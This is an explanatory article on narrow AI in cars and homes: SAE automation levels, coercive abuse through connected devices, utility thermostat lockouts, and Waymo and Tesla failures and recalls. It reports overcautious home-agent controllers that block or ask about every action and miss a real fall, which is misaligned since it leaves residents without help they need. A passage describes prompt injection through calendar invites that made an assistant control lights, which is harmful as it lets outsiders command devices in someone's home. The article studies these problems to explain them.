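# Self-driving cars and smart homes: dual use, overreliance, human override and accountability

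## What a car or a home decides for its user

Self-driving cars and smart homes are everyday uses of narrow AI, which is software that makes decisions within one kind of task. A driving system decides when to brake and how far to turn the wheel. A home controller, meaning any software that operates household devices for a person, decides when to run the heating, switch off a light or lock a door. In both cases, the user hands over many small decisions and never reviews most of them.

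Handing decisions over to a car or a home saves effort, and on the road it may prevent crashes. It also brings problems that engineers met earlier in aircraft and factories. The same function that serves a user can also serve somebody who wants to harm that user (dual use). People come to depend on a system more than its performance warrants (overreliance). An override, a human action that cancels, replaces or blocks an automated decision, helps only a person who has the time and knowledge to use it. When an automated decision injures someone, it may be unclear who should be held accountable. How serious each problem is depends a good deal on what the software decides and how fast.

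### Sensing, deciding, acting

Narrow AI in cars and homes runs in a loop. Sensors take a measurement, software picks an action, a brake or switch carries it out, and the sensors measure the result.

A thermostat shows the loop at its simplest. Suppose a resident sets it to 20°C, and its software turns the heat on at half a degree below the setting and off at half a degree above. When the sensor reads 19.4°C, the software compares that with the setting and closes a switch to start the boiler. The room warms over the next twenty minutes until the reading passes 20.5°C and the switch opens. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. If the software gets something wrong, the room slowly becomes too hot or too cold, and the resident has plenty of time to notice.

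A car travelling at 70 mph on a highway will reach a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead in under five seconds. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes in detail how one production car handles this situation. The car is the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with the first version of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway system.

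A radar unit behind the front bumper uses echoes to measure the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing. Software searches the image from a camera at the top of the windshield for the shape of a vehicle. It then combines the radar and camera data, which engineers call fusion, and computes how likely the object is to be a real hazard.

That last step is hard because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments are stationary too, and the gap to any of them closes at the car's own speed. If the software brakes on weak evidence, the car slows sharply for no reason and the driver behind may hit it, but waiting for better evidence means braking late or not at all.

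Ford set this balance separately for each function. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, will brake for a stopped vehicle at lower speeds once the evidence is strong enough. Above 65 mph, Ford designed it not to respond to any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Automatic emergency braking also works at higher speeds, but it requires a high level of confidence before it acts. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level for a stationary vehicle in conditions such as highway speed and darkness.

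So at 70 mph the loop can run repeatedly without triggering the brakes, even when every sensor is working. The driver then has whatever is left of the five seconds.

### The six levels of driving automation

A standard called J3016 sets out which of these jobs belong to the software and which to the human. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued it in 2014, and regulators and manufacturers now use it as their common vocabulary. The current text, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels of driving automation.

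| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Who acts when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | Driver |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2: partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3: conditional automation | Drives itself under set conditions | System | Human, after a request |
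| 4: high automation (driverless cars) | Drives itself under set conditions | System | System |
| 5: full automation | Drives itself everywhere | System | System |

The biggest step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it more plainly: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 3 the human may stop watching but must respond to the system's request to take over. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, says the system must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after that request.

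Levels 3 and 4 can look identical to a passenger, since in both the car drives itself and nobody is watching the road. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) attributes the difference largely to fallback, which is what happens when the car meets something it cannot handle. A Level 3 system hands control back to a person, while a Level 4 system must by itself reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

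A level applies to whichever feature is running, though people often treat it as a property of the car. The same car can be at Level 0 in a parking lot and at Level 2 on the highway ten minutes later. Levels also reflect roles that SAE assigns by design, though people often read them as descriptions of what drivers actually do. A driver who stops watching during a Level 2 trip still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it steps in for a moment and does not take over any part of the driving for a sustained period.

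### Where current products stand

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, even in hands-free mode. Drivers may let go of the wheel but must keep their eyes on the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In December 2026, *‘The price is really the point’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that drivers had covered more than a billion hands-free miles with it across North America and 18 European countries, and that it cost $495 a year. It is a little unclear which version is the newest. Ford's *2025 BlueCruise Trends* (2026) promised version 1.5, with automatic lane changes, for three Ford and Lincoln models during 2026, but Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, still described 1.4 in December as the version on Ford's new vehicles. Ford plans a second generation of BlueCruise for 2027, starting with a $28,350 electric pickup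 called the Fathom. The new system should drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, including merges and interchanges, but will still be Level 2, according to Golson (2026) in *Even The Cheapest Ford Fathom Will Have The Hardware For Level 2*.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does much more of the driving than BlueCruise. It handles traffic lights and pedestrians, and it parks at the destination. Both are Level 2 systems because the levels are based on who is responsible, not on how capable the software is. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary crash report, records that Tesla classes FSD (Supervised) as Level 2. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions, including outright purchases, and states in a footnote that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

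In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (FSD) to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, but it kept the old name in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Every owner who switches FSD on is the driver until unsupervised driving comes to customers' cars, which Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said will happen around the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

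Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 driverless taxis. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later its fleet had about 4,000 cars, according to the news site Semafor (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). California state data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

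Tesla operates taxis both with and without safety drivers. According to its July 2026 listing, the cars in the San Francisco Bay Area ran on FSD (Supervised) with a safety driver, while those in Austin, Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities were moving to unsupervised operation. On September 3, 2026, a small number of Cybercabs, which Tesla built only for driverless use, began commercial service in Austin. The Cybercab belongs at Level 4. A chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists a steering wheel and pedals as optional at that level, and the Cybercab has neither permanently attached.

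The Cybercab's legal standing is less settled than its level of automation. On the day of the launch, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car as meeting federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000. Tesla has answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. Tesla has said that private buyers may get Cybercabs before the end of 2026. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) objects that those buyers would have no way to use them yet.

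### The conditions a system can handle

The "set conditions" of Levels 3 and 4 are called a driving system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it to work in. Level 2 systems have one too.

The most visible limit of a Waymo car's operating domain is the boundary of its service area. Waymo expands that area in steps, and in October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

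The first version of BlueCruise had more complicated operating conditions. Its hands-free mode worked only in "Blue Zones", which are highways with dedicated entrance and exit ramps, detailed digital maps, and lanes and curves within certain limits. It also needed visible markings on both sides of the lane. If the driver accelerated past 80 mph, the system switched to a second mode, which required hands on the wheel but had no road restrictions and allowed cruising at up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode could stay on in a work zone, though closed or narrowed lanes usually switched it off.

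Some parts of a system may not be able to cope even inside its operating domain. Hands-free BlueCruise ran at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph its cruise control did not brake for vehicles that were already stopped. A driver travelling between those speeds could follow all of Ford's conditions and still be the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car. The NTSB noted that the owner's manual did not state the 65 mph limit.

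### Three kinds of home controller

Homes have no automation scale as widely used as SAE's. Home controllers can be sorted by where their decisions come from, which may be a rule someone wrote, a pattern software has learned, or a language model's interpretation of a request.

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of home automation. Home Assistant, a free open-source program popular with hobbyists, lets people write "automations", such as "at sunset, if anyone is home, turn on the hall light". The person makes the decision in advance, and the software only detects when to carry it out. In theory, this gives the resident a lot of control, but *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) observes that the program takes technical skill to set up and maintain, and that some people abandon it.

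Google's Nest Learning Thermostat records the temperatures that people set by hand over the first days and weeks, builds a schedule from them, and keeps adjusting it. It can learn to lower the heating at 10 p.m. on Tuesdays, for example, without anyone writing that rule. Because the schedule is based on past behaviour, a resident whose shifts change will for a while have heating timed for their old shifts.

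A home agent is a home controller built on a language model. It interprets requests and chooses device actions itself. Home Assistant can serve as the base for one, since users can connect a commercial language model to it by entering their account details. The model may be able to do many other tasks, but the home agent is narrow because of its job and the limited set of devices it can control.

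One common design for such agents, called ReAct, makes the basic loop explicit by alternating steps of reasoning, acting and observing. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez give the example of changing the status of one robot vacuum in a house with several, docked on different floors. The command is simple, but the agent has to find the right vacuum, since the command would also succeed on the wrong one. It has to look through the devices, pick the one that fits the request, send the command and read back the result.

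How much a home agent can decide depends on the interface its installer gives it. Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models covers only the devices the owner has exposed and leaves out administrative tasks. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used a broader interface in their experiments because they wanted their agents to have more autonomy. An agent with this access can stop a running automation or create a new one. If it creates one, its interpretation of a single sentence becomes a fixed rule that may run for months after everyone has forgotten the conversation.

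### Cars and homes compared

Conditional automation falls between the first two columns below, with a human who need not watch but must answer a request within seconds.

| | Partial automation | Driverless cars | Home controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The system steers and sets the speed; the driver decides everything else | The system, within its operational design domain | The author of a rule, software that has learned a habit, or a language model |
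| Who watches? | The driver, throughout | The system; no human in the car has to | Usually nobody; residents notice the results |
| How long is there to step in? | Seconds at most, possibly with no warning | No human in the car has to step in | Minutes or hours for heating; almost no time for a door that unlocks |
| What happens if nobody does? | The car carries on, even toward a hazard the system has not detected | The car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition | The device stays as it is until the next rule, habit or request changes it |

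## Dual use: how a helpful function can be turned against its users

Governments first used the term "dual use" in diplomacy and export control, for goods and technology with both civilian and military applications. For example, the US Department of Defense developed the satellite navigation system GPS for military use, and drivers now use it to get directions.

The term has since widened to cover benefit and harm in general. In this broader sense, a function is dual-use if it serves its user and someone can also use it, without changing it, to harm that user or others. For example, remote heating control lets a resident warm the house on the way home, but it also lets anyone else with the password make the house cold.

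In dual use, a function works as its makers built it, but someone uses it against the people it was meant to help. If a woman wakes up in a house at 12°C because the temperature sensor has failed, the heating has malfunctioned and a repair will fix it. If her former husband has lowered the setting from his phone in another city, the heating is working as built but serving his purpose, so there is nothing to repair. Overreliance concerns how she treats the heating, because whatever made the house cold, she may have stopped checking a system that she had good reason to distrust.

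### Partners and former partners

The clearest cases come from abusive relationships. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), a briefing from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines coercive control as a pattern of abusive behaviour over time that creates fear and denies independence. Connected devices suit this kind of abuse because they work remotely and at all hours.

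A car's app can show where the car is and has been, and send an alert when it leaves a chosen area. The person holding the phone can also lock the doors, sound the horn, change the cabin temperature and start or stop the engine. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *Technology facilitated abuse using connected cars* adds that some apps can start a recording inside the cabin. Carmakers sell the same connection as a safety feature because it can call for help after a crash or warn that a child is still in the back seat. The institute considers cars especially important because victims of abuse often need one to leave.

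According to *Still unsafe*, a paper on online safety for women, abusers have reportedly changed the room or water temperature in victims' homes remotely to make them doubt their own minds. *Safeguarding patients from technology-facilitated abuse in clinical settings*, a review for health workers, lists video doorbells, voice assistants and even light bulbs among the devices people have used to monitor others. A doorbell camera that shows a resident who is at the door also lets her partner see when she goes out and who comes back with her.

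A device can expose someone even when nobody means to spy. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) describes an internet-connected scale that sent a secret lover's weight to the betrayed partner's phone.

Little of this requires hacking, because the abuser may have set up the account or may still share it. eSafety warns that family accounts, paired keys and secondary profiles can leave a former partner in control until someone finds and removes each one. Cutting a car's data connection stops the tracking, but it can also disable the emergency call button. California legislators passed SB 1394, a bill to create a legal process for quickly ending an abuser's access to a car's app. American Community Media's *Domestic violence abusers may no longer be able to track their partners* quotes one supporter, a law professor who runs a domestic violence clinic, calling the safety and privacy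 of a car "crucial to my clients".

### How common the abuse is

Abuse through technology in general is common, but there is no good figure for abuse through cars and household devices.

The best survey evidence is Australian. eSafety reports that 51% of a representative sample of more than 4,500 adults had experienced technology-facilitated abuse in their lives. It also reports that 37% of those people had experienced it in a current or former intimate relationship, which implies that a partner or former partner had abused roughly a fifth of all adults in this way. *TFA Victimisation Fact Sheet 1* (2022), from ANROWS, the research organisation that published the survey, gives the partner share as 40% for women and 32% for men. Women were twice as likely as men to say that the abuse had made them afraid (26% against 13%). The survey covered every kind of technology, including the sharing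 of intimate images, so abuse through connected devices can be no more common than these figures suggest and may be much rarer.

Figures from support services are harder to interpret. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, recorded 967 referrals to its specialist technology and economic abuse team in the year to March 2026, up 78% from 542 the year before. But 414 of the 967 people reported economic abuse, such as a partner forcing them into car loans. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* says that reports of smart-device misuse to Refuge are also growing, but gives no number. Referrals can also rise because more people recognise the problem or hear about the team.

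A widely quoted American figure is an even weaker measure of prevalence. *A Domestic Violence Dystopia*, a law review article, reports that 97% of domestic violence services in a 2014 survey said abusers used technology to harass, monitor or threaten the services' clients. A service with one such client among hundreds could truthfully answer yes.

### Instructions from the wrong source

Home agents add another route for abuse because they act on language. An agent has to distinguish its user's instructions from other text and speech, and an outsider can plant an instruction where the agent will read or hear it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In a demonstration that eSafety cites from a 2025 *Wired* article, researchers put hostile instructions in calendar invitations, and Google's Gemini assistant later followed them, turning off lights and moving blinds. eSafety warns that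 abusers could do the same but cites no case of this.

This could be called either dual use or a malfunction. The agent read a calendar and carried out a request, as its makers intended, but nobody designed it to obey strangers. Dual use seems the better description when someone has planted the words, because the attacker is exploiting the ability that makes the agent useful. If a character in a television drama says "turn off the lights" and the agent complies, it has made a mistake that serves nobody's purpose.

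Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, tested agents on both situations. They acted out and filmed short scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. For each of the 17 clips, a controller received a proposed action, such as switching off a light or raising an alarm, and had to execute it, block it or ask the user. In seven clips, people were speaking but not to the agent. In three, the apparent command came from a television or another screen. Others showed false health alarms, such as a yoga pose that resembled a fall. Only three clips, two with genuine commands and one with a real fall, called for action.

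A controller that never acts gets 14 of the 17 clips right, an accuracy of 82%, but it leaves the person who fell lying on the floor.

To avoid rewarding this, Zhang and colleagues reported two other measures. The unsafe-execution rate is the share of the 14 no-action clips in which the controller acted anyway. The safe-completion rate is the share of the three necessary actions that it carried out. A perfect controller would score 0% on unsafe execution and 100% on safe completion. The table gives the counts used to calculate both rates for some of the setups.

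| Controller | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
| Traditional detectors | 14 | 3 | 17.6% |
| Vision model, minimal prompt | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Audio-visual model with transcripts | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Three specialist agents | 0 | 0 | 82.4% |
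| A model judging between two others | 1 | 1 | 64.7% |

The detectors respond to surface cues such as a wake word, a body position or text on a screen. Zhang and colleagues noted what a conventional detector would do in each scene instead of running real ones. Every scene contained a cue, so the expected response was always to act.

The other setups used models that take in images or sound as well as text, and erred heavily towards doing nothing. All nine configurations missed the fall. The three specialists, which separately checked who was being addressed, whether the action was safe and whether anyone had authorised it, voted to block every time. Giving the vision model a transcript of the speech made it less safe, apparently because the transcripts were noisy.

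The audio-visual model's score of 5.9% is partly a result of the scoring. With transcripts, the model asked the user in all 17 clips, but asking counted as correct in only one, where two occupants wanted different things. Still, a resident who has to confirm everything gains little from the automation. The model also wasn't consistently careful. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test under five random settings with one of the other prompts, its decision changed in 16 of the 17 scenes.

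A system that always chose correctly between the detectors and the vision model would get 16 clips (94.1%) right, but nobody has built one. For falls, Zhang and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach in which a physical sensor raises the alarm and a model screens out false alarms.

This pilot is too small to show how safe home agents are. A single clip changes the unsafe-execution rate by 7 percentage points and the safe-completion rate by 33. The models were fairly small, with 30 billion and 7 billion parameters, and stronger commercial ones may do better. Only three clips involved commands from a screen, and no attacker was adjusting the wording until it worked. Regardless of sample size, a manufacturer could report high accuracy for an agent that is nearly useless in an emergency, because in most homes the right action is usually to do nothing.

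### When the electricity company adjusts the thermostat

Utility control of thermostats is a harder case because the outsider has the customer's agreement and a respectable reason. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that electricity supply and demand must match at all times, and that a serious mismatch can damage equipment or cause long blackouts. On hot afternoons, a utility can start expensive power plants that sit idle most of the year. It can also pay customers to use less electricity, which is called demand response. With smart thermostats, the utility reduces demand itself by raising the temperature setting in thousands of homes.

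In August 2026, a video circulated in which a Colorado woman described a message on her thermostat, which was at 79°F: "You are not allowed to lower your thermostat set point". The stated reason was stress on the regional grid. According to The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026), she had joined a voluntary programme run by the utility Xcel Energy, which offered new participants credits of about $50 to $150. She accepted that participation was optional, but wanted households with infants or elderly people to have an easier way to opt out. The Daily Dot could not verify her account.

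It is hard to tell whether she could have opted out. On the enrolment page for the programme, AC Rewards, Xcel Energy offers Coloradans $100 for joining and $25 a year, and tells them they can "opt out of any event, any time", an event being a period when the company adjusts thermostats. But Xcel had already run at least one event in Colorado that nobody could opt out of.

On a Tuesday in the summer of 2022, 22,000 Xcel customers lost control of their thermostats for hours. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that some people complained of indoor temperatures as high as 88°F. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said it was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override the setting, and that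 they had chosen to join in return for incentives. Tony Talarico, who had tried to cool his partner's home, said he had no idea a lockout was possible.

Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers*, a fuller set of terms filed with South Dakota's regulator in 2019, shows how a contract can allow such a lockout. It distinguishes "Voluntary Events", which customers may leave at any time, from "Mandatory Events", which they may not. Xcel could call a mandatory event only during a formal grid alert, issued when a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. If Colorado's terms were similar, the 2022 customers had agreed to the lockout, even if they had not read that clause.

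South Dakota's regulator also asked why Xcel Energy should pay customers who can opt out. Xcel replied in *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) that it tracks opt-outs and may change the terms for people who abuse them, or remove those people from the programme. A free opt-out does weaken the scheme, because residents most want cooling on the same afternoons that the grid most needs their air conditioners off.

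In the summer of 2020, Xcel Energy adjusted participants' thermostats in Colorado by 4°F during 15 events, each lasting four or six hours. The consultancy Guidehouse then surveyed participants. On average, 20% said they had opted out of an event, but the figure was 44% among those who knew it was happening, according to the evaluation in Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022). If only people who knew about an event opted out, more than half of the respondents had not known. Advance notice came only through the thermostat's app, though most new participants had expected an app message or an email. So some of the programme's savings came from people who did not know an event was happening.

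Guidehouse also sent a "placebo" survey on a day with no event, and nearly half of those respondents reported a change in comfort too, so such reports don't mean that customers were suffering. About 90% of customers said they were likely to stay in the programme.

Texas had a similar argument in June 2021, when a Houston family "woke up sweating" with their thermostat at 78°F. They were enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, which gave customers entries in a $5,000 sweepstakes and allowed the company EnergyHub to raise their thermostat settings by up to 4 degrees, two to ten times a summer. The television host Tucker Carlson said power companies were doing this without permission. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, rated that false because customers had to enrol and could opt out of any event. But some had not understood what they were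 joining, and the Houston family's thermostat had come with a home security package. Click2Houston's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reported that the local utility, CenterPoint Energy, said it had run a test on June 16.

In all these episodes, the thermostats worked as designed. When a customer enrols knowingly, takes the money and can cancel an adjustment, the function serves her purpose as well as the utility's. A mandatory event is harder to defend, especially when the sign-up page promises that customers can opt out of every event. Consent also comes only from the account holder, while the heat affects everyone in the house, including an infant or a visiting grandparent who never accepted any terms. The Colorado and Texas reports describe discomfort and anger, not injuries, so these events fall short of the harm required by the definition. A lockout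 in a dangerously hot house would meet it, even if the utility had an excellent reason.

### Is every tool dual use?

Because all tools are dual use, calling a product dual use doesn't settle whether anyone should sell it. A kitchen knife can cut bread or a person, and a spiteful husband could always turn down the heating by hand.

But tools differ in how much they help someone who wants to harm others. The husband had to be in the house to change an ordinary thermostat, and his wife could see him and turn the heating back up. With a connected one, he can change the temperature every night from another city, and she may not know that anyone has touched it. *Still unsafe* makes a similar point about devices that act "instantly and silently from a distance", an efficiency that causes harm when the user is an abuser.

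In *Safeguarding the "Internet of Things" for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2025) examined 13 popular devices for "abusability", meaning how easily an abuser could misuse them. The devices included cameras, doorbells, home assistants and an air conditioner. According to eSafety's account of their work, the online portals for managing devices often had weak security and did not alert users to login attempts, so an abuser could quietly change the settings. They tested the devices in early 2020, and newer products may be better.

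Manufacturers can often make abuse harder without removing the useful function. Apple now warns people when someone else's AirTag, a small tracker, is travelling with them, and the tag still helps owners find lost keys and luggage. For homes, eSafety recommends lights or other signs that a sensor is on, and an easily found list of everyone who has access.

Even these protections can be misused. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* points out that many shared services keep a usage history, which one partner can use to monitor the other. A log that lets a woman see who changed her heating could also let her partner see when she got home. A list of who has access reveals much less.

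## How driving systems fail, and how often they crash

A driving system can also cause harm when nobody is misusing it. It may miss an object, misapply a traffic rule, drive in conditions it was not designed for, or stop unnecessarily. It matters a great deal whether the system detects its own error, because it cannot warn anyone about an undetected one (a "silent failure"). The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice a silent failure without help, and in a driverless car there may be nobody to notice it.

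### Missed objects and needless stops

When driving software misses an object, it usually gives no warning. It searches the sensor data for vehicles, people and obstacles, and if it finds none, it treats the road as clear. Low sun, for example, can wash out a camera image without blanking it. The software still receives a picture, and its output is the same for a truck hidden in the glare as for an empty lane.

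Engineers can add a separate check on image quality. If the contrast drops too far, the car can warn the driver or refuse to continue.

In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concerns that FSD may fall short on detection or driver warnings when visibility is poor, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The escalation is not a finding that the cars are defective.

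Braking on weaker evidence would mean fewer missed objects but more needless stops, which can be just as dangerous on a fast road.

At about 9.25 p.m. on October 6, 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semi-trailer truck clipped it and pushed it into a second truck, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. Just after 3 a.m. on October 31, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford F-350 pickup hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died.

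*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. In both reports, Tesla verified that a driver assistance system was engaged and listed the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla redacted the part that might explain why the cars stopped.

The software may have reacted to an obstacle that wasn't there. But some Level 2 systems stop the car when a driver ignores repeated alerts, so the software may have worked as intended, on a road where stopping was deadly. The public reports don't establish which happened.

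A needless stop is a silent failure even though everyone in the car can feel it. The software can detect that the car has stopped but not that the stop was a mistake, because the data that caused the stop also appear to justify it. In a Level 2 car, an alert driver can press the accelerator. A driverless car may stay where it is, and stopping is also its usual fallback when something else goes wrong.

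### Traffic rules and design limits

A car can break traffic laws even when it detects everything around it. Emirates 24/7 also reports that in October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes.

School zones show why traffic rules can be difficult for software. The lower speed limit often applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. The car must read the sign, work out whether the zone is active, and slow down in time if it is. If the car misjudges whether the zone is active, it will drive at the speed it has calculated to be legal, and nothing in the system will indicate an error.

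In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts about 1,000 vehicles, including Model Ys and Cybercabs. The evidence is three videos from social media, and there are no reports of crashes or injuries. NHTSA began reviewing the petition on October 9 to decide whether to grant it, so the claim is still an allegation.

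In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet, because they could miss a police officer's hand signals. CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a fix.

Some of the conditions that define a system's operational design domain are hard to measure, and makers may also have set the limits too broadly. Otherwise, driving outside the domain should be the easiest failure to detect, since software can compare the car's position with a map or its speed with a limit.

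Waymo seems to have done that with flooded roads. In spring 2026, it recalled 3,791 cars because, an NHTSA notice said, they could "slow and then drive into standing water" on higher-speed roads. The cars slowed because they had detected the water, but they wrongly treated it as something they could drive through. While it developed a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, and every affected car had these changes by April 20. Until then, a car could drive into a flood while meeting every condition Waymo had set for it.

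### The school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving past them.

The cause was a conflict between two reasonable aims. Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, so a car would move if it calculated that it was in the way of one. This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem.

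In a software release dated August 20, 2025, Waymo changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet was using the release by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to get out of the way, even though the red lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this explanation in its filing, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

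This was also a silent failure. The cars' sensors were working and the software had recognised a bus, but it prioritised one aim over the other and calculated that passing the bus was right.

In Waymo's first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's engineers were already analysing a rise in such events and found the cause that month.

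On October 30, an internal safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it in stages from November 5, and all affected cars had it by November 17. Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall on December 2, after the fix was in place, and the company filed it on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

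Waymo therefore considered the repair complete before the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted the company to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

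By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 incidents, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that incidents had continued after the recall. They may not all have had the same cause. On January 12, a car stopped for a bus and drove on only after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were not active, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

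On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether an earlier recall worked. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

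Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Bot Mutiny also notes that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing.

Without that total, it is hard to say how badly the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there had been 10 incidents in those two months and 12 in the next twelve, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by 80%. NHTSA's statement shows that cars kept passing buses after the fix, but the fix may still have made this less frequent.

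Waymo's reply is also consistent with more than one explanation. Further updates may have solved the problem by spring. But a citation requires someone to record the car and a police officer to act on the recording, and schools are closed for much of the summer. A count of illegal passes from Waymo's own sensors would be better evidence than a count of citations.

### One fault in thousands of cars

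The school-bus fault is a common-mode failure, meaning one fault that appears in many devices at once because they share software or a service. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a mistake in one release reached about 3,000 of them within weeks. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but one driver's mistake does not spread to thousands of others.

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction shows how such failures cluster. On April 19, 2026, five of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

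Cars with the same software approaching the same cones don't make mistakes independently, so once one has driven into the closure, the next probably will too. If seven drivers each had an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, the chance of all seven making it would be one in 100 trillion.

A fleet's past record is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform than the record of a group of human drivers would be. A software release can introduce a new error, as happened in August 2025. The cars may also all mishandle a situation that none of them has met before. But shared software also lets a good fix spread just as quickly. The school-bus update reached every affected car in 12 days.

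### Proving that a fix worked

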